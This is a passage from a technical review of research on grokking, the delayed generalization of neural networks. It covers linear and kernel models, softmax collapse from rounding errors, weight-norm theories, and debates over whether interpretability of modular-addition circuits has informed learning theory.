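The theories that derive the waves mostly don't explain the delay. Other researchers have studied the delay by itself, often in models too simple to contain a circuit. Kumar and colleagues' polynomial network had to change its features to generalize, but Boursier and colleagues showed, with a two-weight example, that a linear model can generalize late without changing its features.

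### A threshold that the test loss crosses late

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear model (the student) to copy the outputs of another linear model (the teacher). Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the student learns from $N$ examples by gradient descent on squared error. The training and test losses both measure how far the student's weights are from the teacher's, but the training loss scales the error in each direction by how much the training inputs vary along it. A limited random sample varies very little along some directions, so errors there barely raise the training loss.

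A case with two weights shows the effect. Suppose that inputs in general have variance 1 along both directions, while the training inputs have variance 1 along one and only 0.01 along the other. If both errors start at 1, and time is in units of one over the learning rate, the losses are

$$L_{\text{train}}=e^{-4t}+0.01\,e^{-0.04t},\qquad L_{\text{test}}=e^{-4t}+e^{-0.04t}$$

Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, about 95% of answers are correct once the loss reaches 0.005. The training loss reaches this level at $t\approx 17$ and the test loss at $t\approx 132$. The error along the neglected direction shrinks at the same rate throughout, so the model undergoes no abrupt change at $t=132$. If $\nu$ is the smallest variance in the training set, the late test loss is the training loss divided by $\nu$, and the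 test loss reaches 0.005 later than the training loss by $\ln(1/\nu)/(4\nu)$.

For large random samples, $\nu$ is about $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma=d/N$. The late test loss is about twice the training loss at $\gamma=0.1$ and about 380 times as large at $\gamma=0.9$. The delay grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the training inputs don't vary along some directions, and the student never learns the teacher's weights along them. Simulations with 1,000 input dimensions matched these predictions without fitted parameters.

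*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, which predict from similarities between examples. Adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs could widen the gap, as a larger $\gamma$ does here. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) gives a proof of grokking in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay.

Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in their setting is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". This describes their model fairly, but not the networks in which grokking was first reported. Without weight decay, the test loss in Levi and colleagues' model falls at a rate proportional to the training loss, so it can never rise. In Power and colleagues' division run, the test loss rose before it fell.

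### Noise that almost separates the data

A linear classifier can produce the missing rise. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) studies the task of telling apart two clouds of points at opposite ends of one axis, with strong noise along $d$ other directions. If the clouds have no width along the main axis, the problem reduces to one where every point has the same label. The classifier computes $S\cdot x+b$, where $x$ is the noise, and it generalizes perfectly only if the bias $b$ outgrows the weights $S$.

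The outcome depends on whether some direction in the noise puts all the training points on the same side of the origin. If one does, the classifier can keep lowering its loss by relying on it, and test accuracy stays imperfect. For large samples, such a direction almost surely exists when $\gamma>1/2$ and almost surely doesn't when $\gamma<1/2$. (The paper reverses these two cases in one passage.) Below 1/2, the weights converge to a finite size while the bias keeps growing logarithmically with time. Just below 1/2, that finite size is very large, so the bias takes a very long time to exceed it.

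Beck and colleagues solved a version with only two training points, in which the weights settle at a size (relative to the noise) of

$$\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}\ln\frac{1}{1-2\gamma}$$

For 95% test accuracy, the bias has to be 1.645 times as large as this. If the noise is strong enough for the weights to settle first, reaching that size takes about 10 units of time at $\gamma=0.4$, 1,000 at 0.49 and 53,000 at 0.499. Both training points are on the correct side almost immediately.

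Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in general occurs near critical points of this kind, where a memorizing solution has only just become unstable. The long delays that Power and colleagues found near the minimum training set size fit this conjecture. But Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory also has a critical dataset size, so the delays alone don't show which kind of threshold is involved.

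### Learning a feature is not yet answering correctly

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, separate three events often grouped under the word "grokking": fitting the training data, learning the useful feature, and reaching a given test accuracy. Each input contains one useful number, the label (+1 or −1) times a small constant $\varepsilon$, and $d$ irrelevant random numbers. The model multiplies the useful number by a product of two weights, $uv$, and adds a weighted sum of the irrelevant ones. The quantity $\theta=\varepsilon uv$ measures how much the model relies on the useful feature, and it should end at 1.

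By chance, the irrelevant numbers correlate with the training labels, and the model quickly uses them to fit most of those labels. The useful feature grows much more slowly. Without weight decay and for $\gamma<1$, it approximately follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=2\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\,\theta(1-\theta)$$

Meanwhile, the norm of the irrelevant weights shrinks as $(1-\theta)\sqrt{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$, and test accuracy depends on the ratio of $\theta$ to this norm.

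With $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\theta$ starting at 0.001, the feature is half learned at about $t=3{,}450$, but test accuracy is then only 63% because the irrelevant weights still add a lot of noise. Accuracy reaches 95% at about $t=4{,}250$, when $\theta\approx0.83$. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the gap between these two times becomes much longer than the time needed to learn the feature to any fixed level. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured a similar gap in trained networks.

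Grokking in this model doesn't require weight decay, and adding it makes grokking happen later. In the example, $\lambda=0.0001$ delays 95% test accuracy to about $t=5{,}200$, and with $\lambda=0.001$ the model never reaches it, because the penalty drives $\theta$ to zero. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner, so this model's mechanism can't be the main cause of the delay there. This model also receives its useful feature as a separate input and only has to amplify it. Gning and Dohmatob say the next step is to study networks that have to discover their features.

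### Modular addition without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, returned to modular arithmetic but replaced the network with a kernel machine, which answers a new question according to its similarity to each training question. One of their similarity measures is

$$k(x,x')=(x^\top Mx')^2$$

where $x$ holds the one-hot lists for $a$ and $b$, and $M$ is a table of $2p$ rows and $2p$ columns. At the start, $M$ is the identity matrix. The similarity of two different questions is then 1 if they share their first or second number, and 0 otherwise. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that kernels of this kind generalize badly.

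The method, called a Recursive Feature Machine, improves $M$ by repeating these steps:

1. Solve a system of linear equations to find the predictor that fits every training answer exactly.
2. At each training question $j$, calculate the gradients $J_j$, which record how strongly each of the $2p$ inputs affects each of the $p$ scores.
3. Multiply $J_j$ by its own transpose and average over the $n$ training questions:

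$$G=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n J_jJ_j^\top$$

4. Replace $M$ with the square root of $G$ and start again.

$G$ is the average gradient outer product. For the function $f=3x_1$, the gradient with respect to $(x_1,x_2)$ is $(3,0)$, so the only nonzero entry of $G$ is a 9 for $x_1$, and the next round does not use $x_2$. For $f=x_1+x_2$, all four entries are 1, and the two off-diagonal entries show that the inputs act together. Each round increases the influence of whatever the last predictor was most sensitive to. The method computes gradients of the predictor but never uses gradient descent to train it.

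With $p=61$, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed constant for about eight rounds, then accuracy rose sharply to 100%. Training loss was zero in every round, so it could not be used to predict the jump. But $M$ had been changing steadily from the start, as the block linking $a$ to $b$ became circulant. The entries of a circulant block are constant along diagonals that wrap around the edges, though in some cases here the diagonals ran the other way. For multiplication, the pattern appeared after the researchers reordered the numbers as successive powers of 2.

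Each row of a circulant table is the row above it shifted by one place. With $p=5$ and a first row of $(2,1,0,0,1)$, the table multiplies a wave of frequency 1 by 2.62 and a wave of frequency 2 by 0.38. A circulant table may change a wave's strength and phase, but not its frequency. A kernel machine with a circulant block therefore compares numbers by their Fourier components.

Mallinar and colleagues tested whether these features are enough. They filled a block with random numbers, forced it to be circulant, and used it to transform the inputs of an ordinary kernel machine. The machine learned addition and multiplication without feature learning, and did better than the recursive method. Two-layer networks with squared activations, also given transformed inputs and trained on 17.5% of the table, reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks with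 one-hot inputs had not done so after 3,000. The networks that learned from one-hot inputs on half of the table developed circulant patterns in their first-layer weights.

The Fourier features therefore don't depend on attention, neurons or gradient descent. They reflect the shifts between rows of the addition table, and very different learners find them if they can adapt their features. The evidence that the kernel machine also runs the decoded algorithm is weaker. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a quadratic kernel with suitable circulant blocks computes the Fourier multiplication algorithm, but their proof uses the full table and a separate matrix for each answer, while the actual method uses part of the table and one shared matrix. Any kernel that fits the full table gives the right answers, so the theorem adds only that the kernel machine and the algorithm also agree on inputs that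 are not one-hot.

Other parts of the decoded circuit are specific to the network. The kernel computes products by squaring, as Gromov's neurons do, so it has no counterpart to the multiplication in Nanda's attention heads. Random circulant tables generally contain every frequency, so they don't explain why the transformer uses only five.

### Rounding errors that stop learning

A training loss of zero is harmless in the kernel machine because every round starts with an exact fit, but it stops learning in a network trained by gradient descent. Prieto and colleagues showed that rounding alone can cause this. Suppose the right answer's score exceeds that of all the others combined by $m$. Its probability is then $1/(1+e^{-m})$. At $m=17$, $e^{-m}$ is about $4\times10^{-8}$, and a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds $1+e^{-m}$ to exactly 1. The loss and the gradient that would raise the right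 answer's score both become zero, which Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse.

They tested the explanation mostly on addition modulo 113 without weight decay:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| 64-bit numbers in the softmax | Learning stops later, at higher test accuracy |
| 16-bit numbers | Learning stops earlier |
| Setting the right answer's gradient to zero | Generalization stops, much as in a collapse |
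| A formula that grows more slowly than the exponential | The network groks |
| Random 14-digit binary codes as inputs | Training and test accuracy rise together |

The slower formula replaces $e^x$ with $x+1$ for positive scores and $1/(1-x)$ for negative ones. A score of 20 then outweighs a score of −20 by a factor of 441 instead of $e^{40}$. With this formula, a network with two hidden layers grokked on 40% of the pairs while its weight norm rose substantially. The same network had stayed at chance on the test questions with the standard formula.

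These interventions are good evidence for why some networks never generalize without weight decay. They are less direct evidence about the delay in networks that do. For that, Prieto and colleagues point to what the gradient does after a perfect fit. It mostly scales the weights up, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the updates and this scaling direction reached 0.9. They removed the scaling part from every update:

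$$g_\perp=g-\frac{w\cdot g}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

For weights $w=(3,4)$ and gradient $g=(1,2)$, removing the part of the gradient parallel to $w$ leaves $(-0.32,\ 0.24)$, which is at right angles to $w$. A transformer trained on subtraction with this change to its gradients reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no period of overfitting.

That result has more than one explanation. Small steps at right angles to the weights hardly change their norm, and Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had already removed the delay in *Omnigrok* by holding the norm fixed. Both experiments show that growing weights prolong the delay, but neither establishes whether the reason is wasted updates, an unfavorable norm or lazy training.

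Later work traced the slingshots of 2022 to the same rounding. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that the loss spikes disappear when only the scores and the loss use 64-bit numbers. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) also removed the spikes, by rewriting the calculation so that it never adds the small number to 1. On $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard loss hit the rounding limit around step 1,250, and test accuracy dropped from 61% to 23%. With the corrected loss, test accuracy kept rising to 85%. The corrected loss still fails once the lead reaches about 88, where 32-bit exponentials become zero. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) treats this underflow as a separate type of collapse.

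### A shell around a core

*A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) describes the delay as movement through the space of possible weights. Random starting weights all have nearly the same norm, because the squares of many random numbers add up to a predictable total. For 100,000 weights of equal variance, the norm typically varies by only about 0.2%, so the starting points lie on a thin shell. Luo and colleagues propose that the memorizing solutions form another shell inside it, and the generalizing solutions form a core at the center.

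Training with the Adam optimizer and a penalty on squared weights first reaches the memorizing shell, at radius $R_M$, and then drifts inward to the core, at radius $R_G$. The average number of steps between the two is approximately

$$\frac{C}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{R_M}{R_G}$$

plus smaller corrections, one of which depends on the number of examples per step. $C$ is a constant that depends mainly on the task. This has the same form as *Omnigrok*'s formula. The new elements are the treatment of Adam's random fluctuations and predictions for the radii themselves. For example, as the learning rate rises, $R_M^2$ should first fall and then rise.

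Luo and colleagues checked the predictions on permutations of five objects and addition modulo 127, with ten runs per setting, and the measured curves had the expected shapes. But they fitted the theoretical curves to the measurements, so this doesn't test whether the theory can predict a grokking time in advance. The derivation also requires small learning rates and many examples per step. A bigger limitation is that the theory assumes the position of the core, when why solutions with smaller norm generalize is a large part of what needs explaining. The theory also doesn't apply to runs where the norm grows during grokking, such as Gromov's or those with Prieto and colleagues' slower formula.

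### From a possible cause to the actual one

Mallinar and colleagues argue that because a kernel machine can grok, a general explanation of grokking cannot depend on weight norms, circuit efficiency or anything else specific to neural networks. This is correct for a theory meant to cover every case, but it doesn't count against a theory about transformers trained with weight decay, because different mechanisms can produce the same learning curve. They also argue that grokking doesn't require a move from lazy to rich training, because the kernel machine's features improve from the first round. But its first predictor uses a fixed kernel, as a lazy network does, and fails on the test questions. So the result supports the claim that a fixed kernel can't learn modular addition, and counts only against the claim that features must stay fixed for a while before they improve.

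Ungrokking can distinguish some of these mechanisms. Varma and colleagues' transformers lost their ability to generalize when training continued on a small subset of the table. Levi and colleagues' student would keep that ability, at least without weight decay, because once its weights match the teacher's, it makes no errors on any subset and further training doesn't change it. Beck and colleagues' classifier would eventually get worse if the remaining points became separable, because its long-run solution depends only on the current training set. The classifier therefore resembles the transformers more than the student does on this test, although nobody has shown that the two models' scores pass through a comparable critical point.

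The most direct evidence comes from Barron and colleagues, who corrected the loss for rounding errors in a similar transformer. It had one layer and four attention heads, and was trained on addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1. With the corrected loss, the network grokked sooner in all five runs and reached 100% test accuracy, compared with an average of 94% with the standard loss. Rounding errors had therefore been slowing generalization and making it less reliable, but generalization was still delayed without them, so they were not the only cause.

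## Interpretability as a source of evidence for theory, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, researchers and philosophers also debated whether decoding a trained network helps explain how it learned. They often used modular addition as an example because Nanda's team had studied both the finished circuit and how it formed. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) separates mechanistic interpretability, which mainly analyzes trained networks, from developmental interpretability, which draws conclusions from the training process. It cites the team's 2023 paper under both.

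### How a network works and how it got there

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use modular addition as one of three case studies. In their account, a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, how the parts affect each other, and how their organization produces the behavior. They define causes by intervention, so X directly causes Y if some change to X would change Y with everything else held fixed.

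Millière and Buckner conclude that decoding can reveal how networks learn algorithms as well as how they run them. They also use the modular addition case to argue against the view that language models are giant lookup tables. The memorization phase fits that view, they write, but the later phases show that transformers can learn general rules. One good example like this is enough to support a claim about what transformers can do, but it is much weaker evidence about what language models actually do. Millière and Buckner acknowledge that toy transformers may differ from language models in architecture, training objective and data as well as size.

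By their own standard for causes, Nanda and colleagues have weaker support for their claim about learning than for their claim about how the network computes its answers. They used ablations to intervene on the computation, not on the circuit's growth.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most interpretability work is limited because it describes the computations a model performs without explaining why they developed. One of their examples is neurons that respond mainly to a single class of output. These once seemed a promising way to interpret a network, but later studies found that they harm performance and are left over from early training. They think a better example for the field is a study of language models that suddenly developed internal syntactic structure. The researchers changed the timing of this development and confirmed that it led to a later improvement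 in grammar.

Biderman and colleagues propose judging a science of training by whether it lets researchers predict a property before a run ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and design training to produce a chosen property. The decoded modular addition circuit is little help with prediction, because researchers need the finished network to identify its key frequencies. Fourier features have been more useful for design, because networks learned modular arithmetic much faster when Mallinar and colleagues gave them circulant inputs.

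Philosophers have also examined what interpretability researchers assume. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field needs help clarifying its concepts and explanatory strategies. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies the field's underlying conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalize. Nanda's transformer supports this conjecture, but Zhong and colleagues could not identify the algorithms that some other small networks used to add perfectly.

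### Targets for theory

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the fullest argument that interpretability helps theorists. They believe a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Interpretability researchers find structures inside networks that theorists then try to derive from first principles, which gives theory "concrete, well-defined targets."

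Simon and colleagues point out that much of classical theory assumes very simple data, which leaves a gap between its predictions and what networks do in practice. They argue that interpretability can uncover cases where the link between the data and the learned mechanism is especially clear, and they cite Nanda's paper as one. The network in that paper learns waves because of the structure of the addition table, which a list of random numbers lacks.

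They mention grokking and progress measures as examples of interpretability researchers' interest in how mechanisms form. Among the observations that have stimulated theory, they name Fourier features in algebraic tasks and induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in a text. They also list the modular-arithmetic models of Gromov, Morwani, Tian and Kunin among the few solvable models that are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, but add that each model of this kind captures only part of how networks learn.

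In return, they expect theory to test interpretability researchers' assumptions, such as the assumption that a circuit occupies a particular part of a network. Modular addition already complicates this assumption, because Liu and Lu found that memorization and generalization share the same neurons.

Several of these authors know the history firsthand. Kunin co-wrote *Alternating Gradient Flows*, and Blake Bordelon co-wrote the 2023 paper on lazy and rich training. Their view of what stimulated the field is therefore informative, but they don't trace how any particular theorem came about. The papers they cite on Fourier features include those by Morwani and Kunin, which explain why networks learn waves but not why they generalize late. This evidence supports the claim that the circuit gave theorists something to explain, but it doesn't show that the circuit helped them explain the delay.

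### Nanda's own assessment

Nanda and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2023 paper that reverse-engineering networks "can be invaluable to understanding their training dynamics." Around the end of that year, Nanda reviewed the project in a comment under Nanda and Lieberum's original post. Nanda now thought the main contribution was proof that researchers can recover a nontrivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network, and called the algorithm itself and the insights about grokking "much less interesting."

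Nanda thought that people overrated the work. Grokking is fragile, since a network immediately generalizes with somewhat more data or memorizes with somewhat less, and it requires long training on the same examples. The Fourier techniques are specific to modular addition and not very useful on real models. But Nanda hoped they would help explain how language models add, and Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed that several models use a version of the Clock algorithm.

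By the time of the review, the paper had more than 100 citations, but Nanda considered many of them "semi-fake" because they cited it only to show that the field existed. Nanda cared more about how many papers would not exist without it. The review names four that built on the work or drew on it substantially: Chughtai and colleagues on groups, Zhong and colleagues on the Pizza algorithm, Morwani and colleagues on margins, and Varma and colleagues on circuit efficiency. The first two decode more networks, and only the last is a theory of the delay in generalization.

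Nanda judged the work by its value for interpretability, with the long-term aim of decoding much more capable systems. A learning theorist could reasonably rank the same results differently.

In the discussion under the post, Nanda also described a video in which Eric Michaud projected a network's embedding from the start of training onto the two directions in which the trained embedding forms a circle. The numbers already formed a rough circle, and finding it depended on knowing the final circuit. The result suggests that the random starting weights favored a particular solution, as He and colleagues later argued in their lottery account, though a single informal demonstration is weak support.

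### A task with only 100 questions

*Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) proposes using tiny tasks as a scientific instrument. Each task is a table of 100 questions about pairs of digits, and the smallest transformer has about 12,000 parameters and trains in minutes. A researcher can therefore test every input, read every weight, train hundreds of networks, and change one property of a task while provably keeping others fixed.

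It is also possible to calculate the best test accuracy that a given training set allows. Suppose that no training question has 7 as its first number. The network then has no direct evidence of what 7 means in that position. If this leaves ten of the 30 test questions to guesswork, with a success rate of about 14%, the highest expected accuracy is

$$\frac{20+10\times 0.14}{30}\approx 0.71$$

With two such rows missing, the ceiling is 43%, and with three it is 14%. These figures depend on which rules the researcher considers possible. For example, if the table were symmetric, a network that treated $a+b$ and $b+a$ alike could fill in a missing row from the matching column.

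To test whether results from such small networks apply to larger ones, Ootani fixed the criteria in advance and trained 360 networks with 12,000, 1 million or 50 million parameters. None of the 144 networks in the ceiling experiment finished above its ceiling by a statistically significant margin. Fewer networks generalized when more rows were missing, partly because a network counted as generalizing only if it reached 70% test accuracy, which is above the ceilings for two and three missing rows.

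One small network with two missing rows still reached 70%. A network that answered each question correctly with probability 0.43 would reach 70% on 30 questions about once in 400 tries. After correction for 144 comparisons, even a final score of 70% would not count as a statistically significant violation, so the absence of violations is weaker evidence than it sounds.

A second experiment gave each digit a code that could differ between the first and second positions. Ootani measured the disagreement by the number of swaps needed to turn one code into the other:

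| Swaps | 12,000 parameters | 1 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 of 12 generalized | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 4 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 8 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Greater disagreement delayed or prevented generalization at every network size, and larger networks did worse. Even with lower learning rates and three times as much training, at most one in 12 of the largest networks generalized with four swaps. This is good evidence that a property of the task, calculated before training, can predict how hard it will be to generalize.

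A third relationship found in earlier experiments was that intermediate weight decay produced the most generalization. This peak disappeared even at 12,000 parameters when Ootani trained the networks from scratch, so it probably reflected the earlier training set-up.

Ootani cites the decoding of modular addition as a precedent for fully reading a small network. But the two relationships that held up come from the task's table and don't involve frequencies or circuits. The tasks also stayed at 100 questions while the networks grew, so the results don't show that the same calculations would help with tasks too large to enumerate.

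Ootani's earlier work on the smallest networks found that, for 16–19% of random seeds, changing only the floating-point environment changed whether the network generalized, though the overall rate of generalization stayed about the same. This is the most important finding for progress measures, and it means that the exact timing of events in a single run is weak evidence for a theory. Nanda and colleagues' order of phases is more secure because it appeared in all five networks they compared.

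### Measurements that have not settled

Ootani also warns against taking the highest test accuracy from a long run, because with only 30 test questions some high scores will be luck. Four networks appeared to beat their ceilings when scored this way. Ootani cites a related problem in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong Xuan Khanh's audit of measurements taken at the moment a network generalizes.

The audit mainly uses effective rank, which estimates how many independent patterns an embedding contains. If $\sigma_i$ are the strengths of the patterns (the singular values) and $q_i=\sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$, the effective rank is

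$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Big)$$

Ten equally strong patterns give a value of 10, and one dominant pattern gives a value near 1.

Khanh trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 59 while holding their weight norm at different fixed levels. In the runs that generalized fastest, the effective rank was about 50 when test accuracy reached 90% but only about 7 after long training. Two neighboring norm levels had similar ranks at generalization, 46 and 48, but ended at 42 and 12, a difference that a researcher measuring only at generalization would have missed. Across norm levels, the rank typically took another 18,000 steps to settle, about as long as the networks had needed to generalize. In a one-layer transformer, the rank at generalization was only 30–50% higher than the final rank.

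Architecture affected when the rank declined. In another transformer, 87% of the decline was complete by the time the model generalized. When Khanh added layer normalization, which rescales a network's activations, that share fell to 25%. This comparison used few random seeds, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Khanh does not attribute the error to any published study, and Nanda and colleagues largely avoid it in their main results because they tracked their measures throughout training and took the key frequencies from the network at the end, long after the jump. But the audit makes it harder to say when a circuit has "formed." Nanda's circuit was contributing to the answers before it was finished, and Gromov's neurons kept changing after the network had reached perfect accuracy. A theory that predicts when a circuit forms therefore has to define which change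 counts as formation.

The end of training can also be an unreliable reference. In some of Khanh's runs, the rank settled at about 22, then fell to about 4 as the weight norm roughly doubled. Nanda and Lieberum's transformer also changed slightly after the point in training that they analyzed. If a network uses a frequency at the jump and later drops it, a restricted loss based on the final frequencies will understate how much of a general solution existed earlier.

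### The case for a smaller role

A skeptic could accept the decoded algorithm and still doubt that it mattered much to theory. The algorithm came from a one-layer transformer performing a single operation, in a setting that Nanda calls fragile. Theorists also already had most of their tools. According to the survey by Simon and colleagues, the neural tangent kernel dates to 2018, as does early work on feature learning in very wide networks and on training's tendency toward large margins. The term "lazy" dates from 2019. Kumar, Lyu and their colleagues could apply these ideas to grokking without knowing how any network adds. Nanda's remark about semi-fake citations also supports the skeptic, because a long list of citing papers is weak evidence of how many needed the result.

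A defender of interpretability would answer that theorists who can calculate largest-margin weights still need a reason to study modular addition. A known circuit also lets them check whether the calculated weights resemble those of real networks.

Someone who defends interpretability as a source of evidence for theory and someone who doubts it would read the same papers differently. The defender would count Morwani and colleagues' theorem as a success for interpretability because it explains circuits that others had decoded. The skeptic would point out that the proof doesn't depend on anyone having decoded them. Kumar and colleagues found that Nanda's transformer did not memorize lazily. The defender could say that a well-understood network had exposed a limit of Kumar and colleagues' theory, but the skeptic could reply that the test didn't require knowing the network's algorithm.

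Part of this disagreement is about what counts as influence. Simon and colleagues claim that interpretability gives theorists things to explain, while the skeptic's arguments mostly show that it did not give them methods or premises, and both can be true. The harder disagreement is over what theorists would have done if nobody had decoded the transformer. Someone might well have discovered the waves soon anyway, since pictures of circles had already appeared and a DeepMind researcher reportedly found the same algorithm independently. Citations can't settle this, but authors' own accounts sometimes help. Mohamadi and colleagues, for example, credit Nanda's results with helping to inspire their construction.
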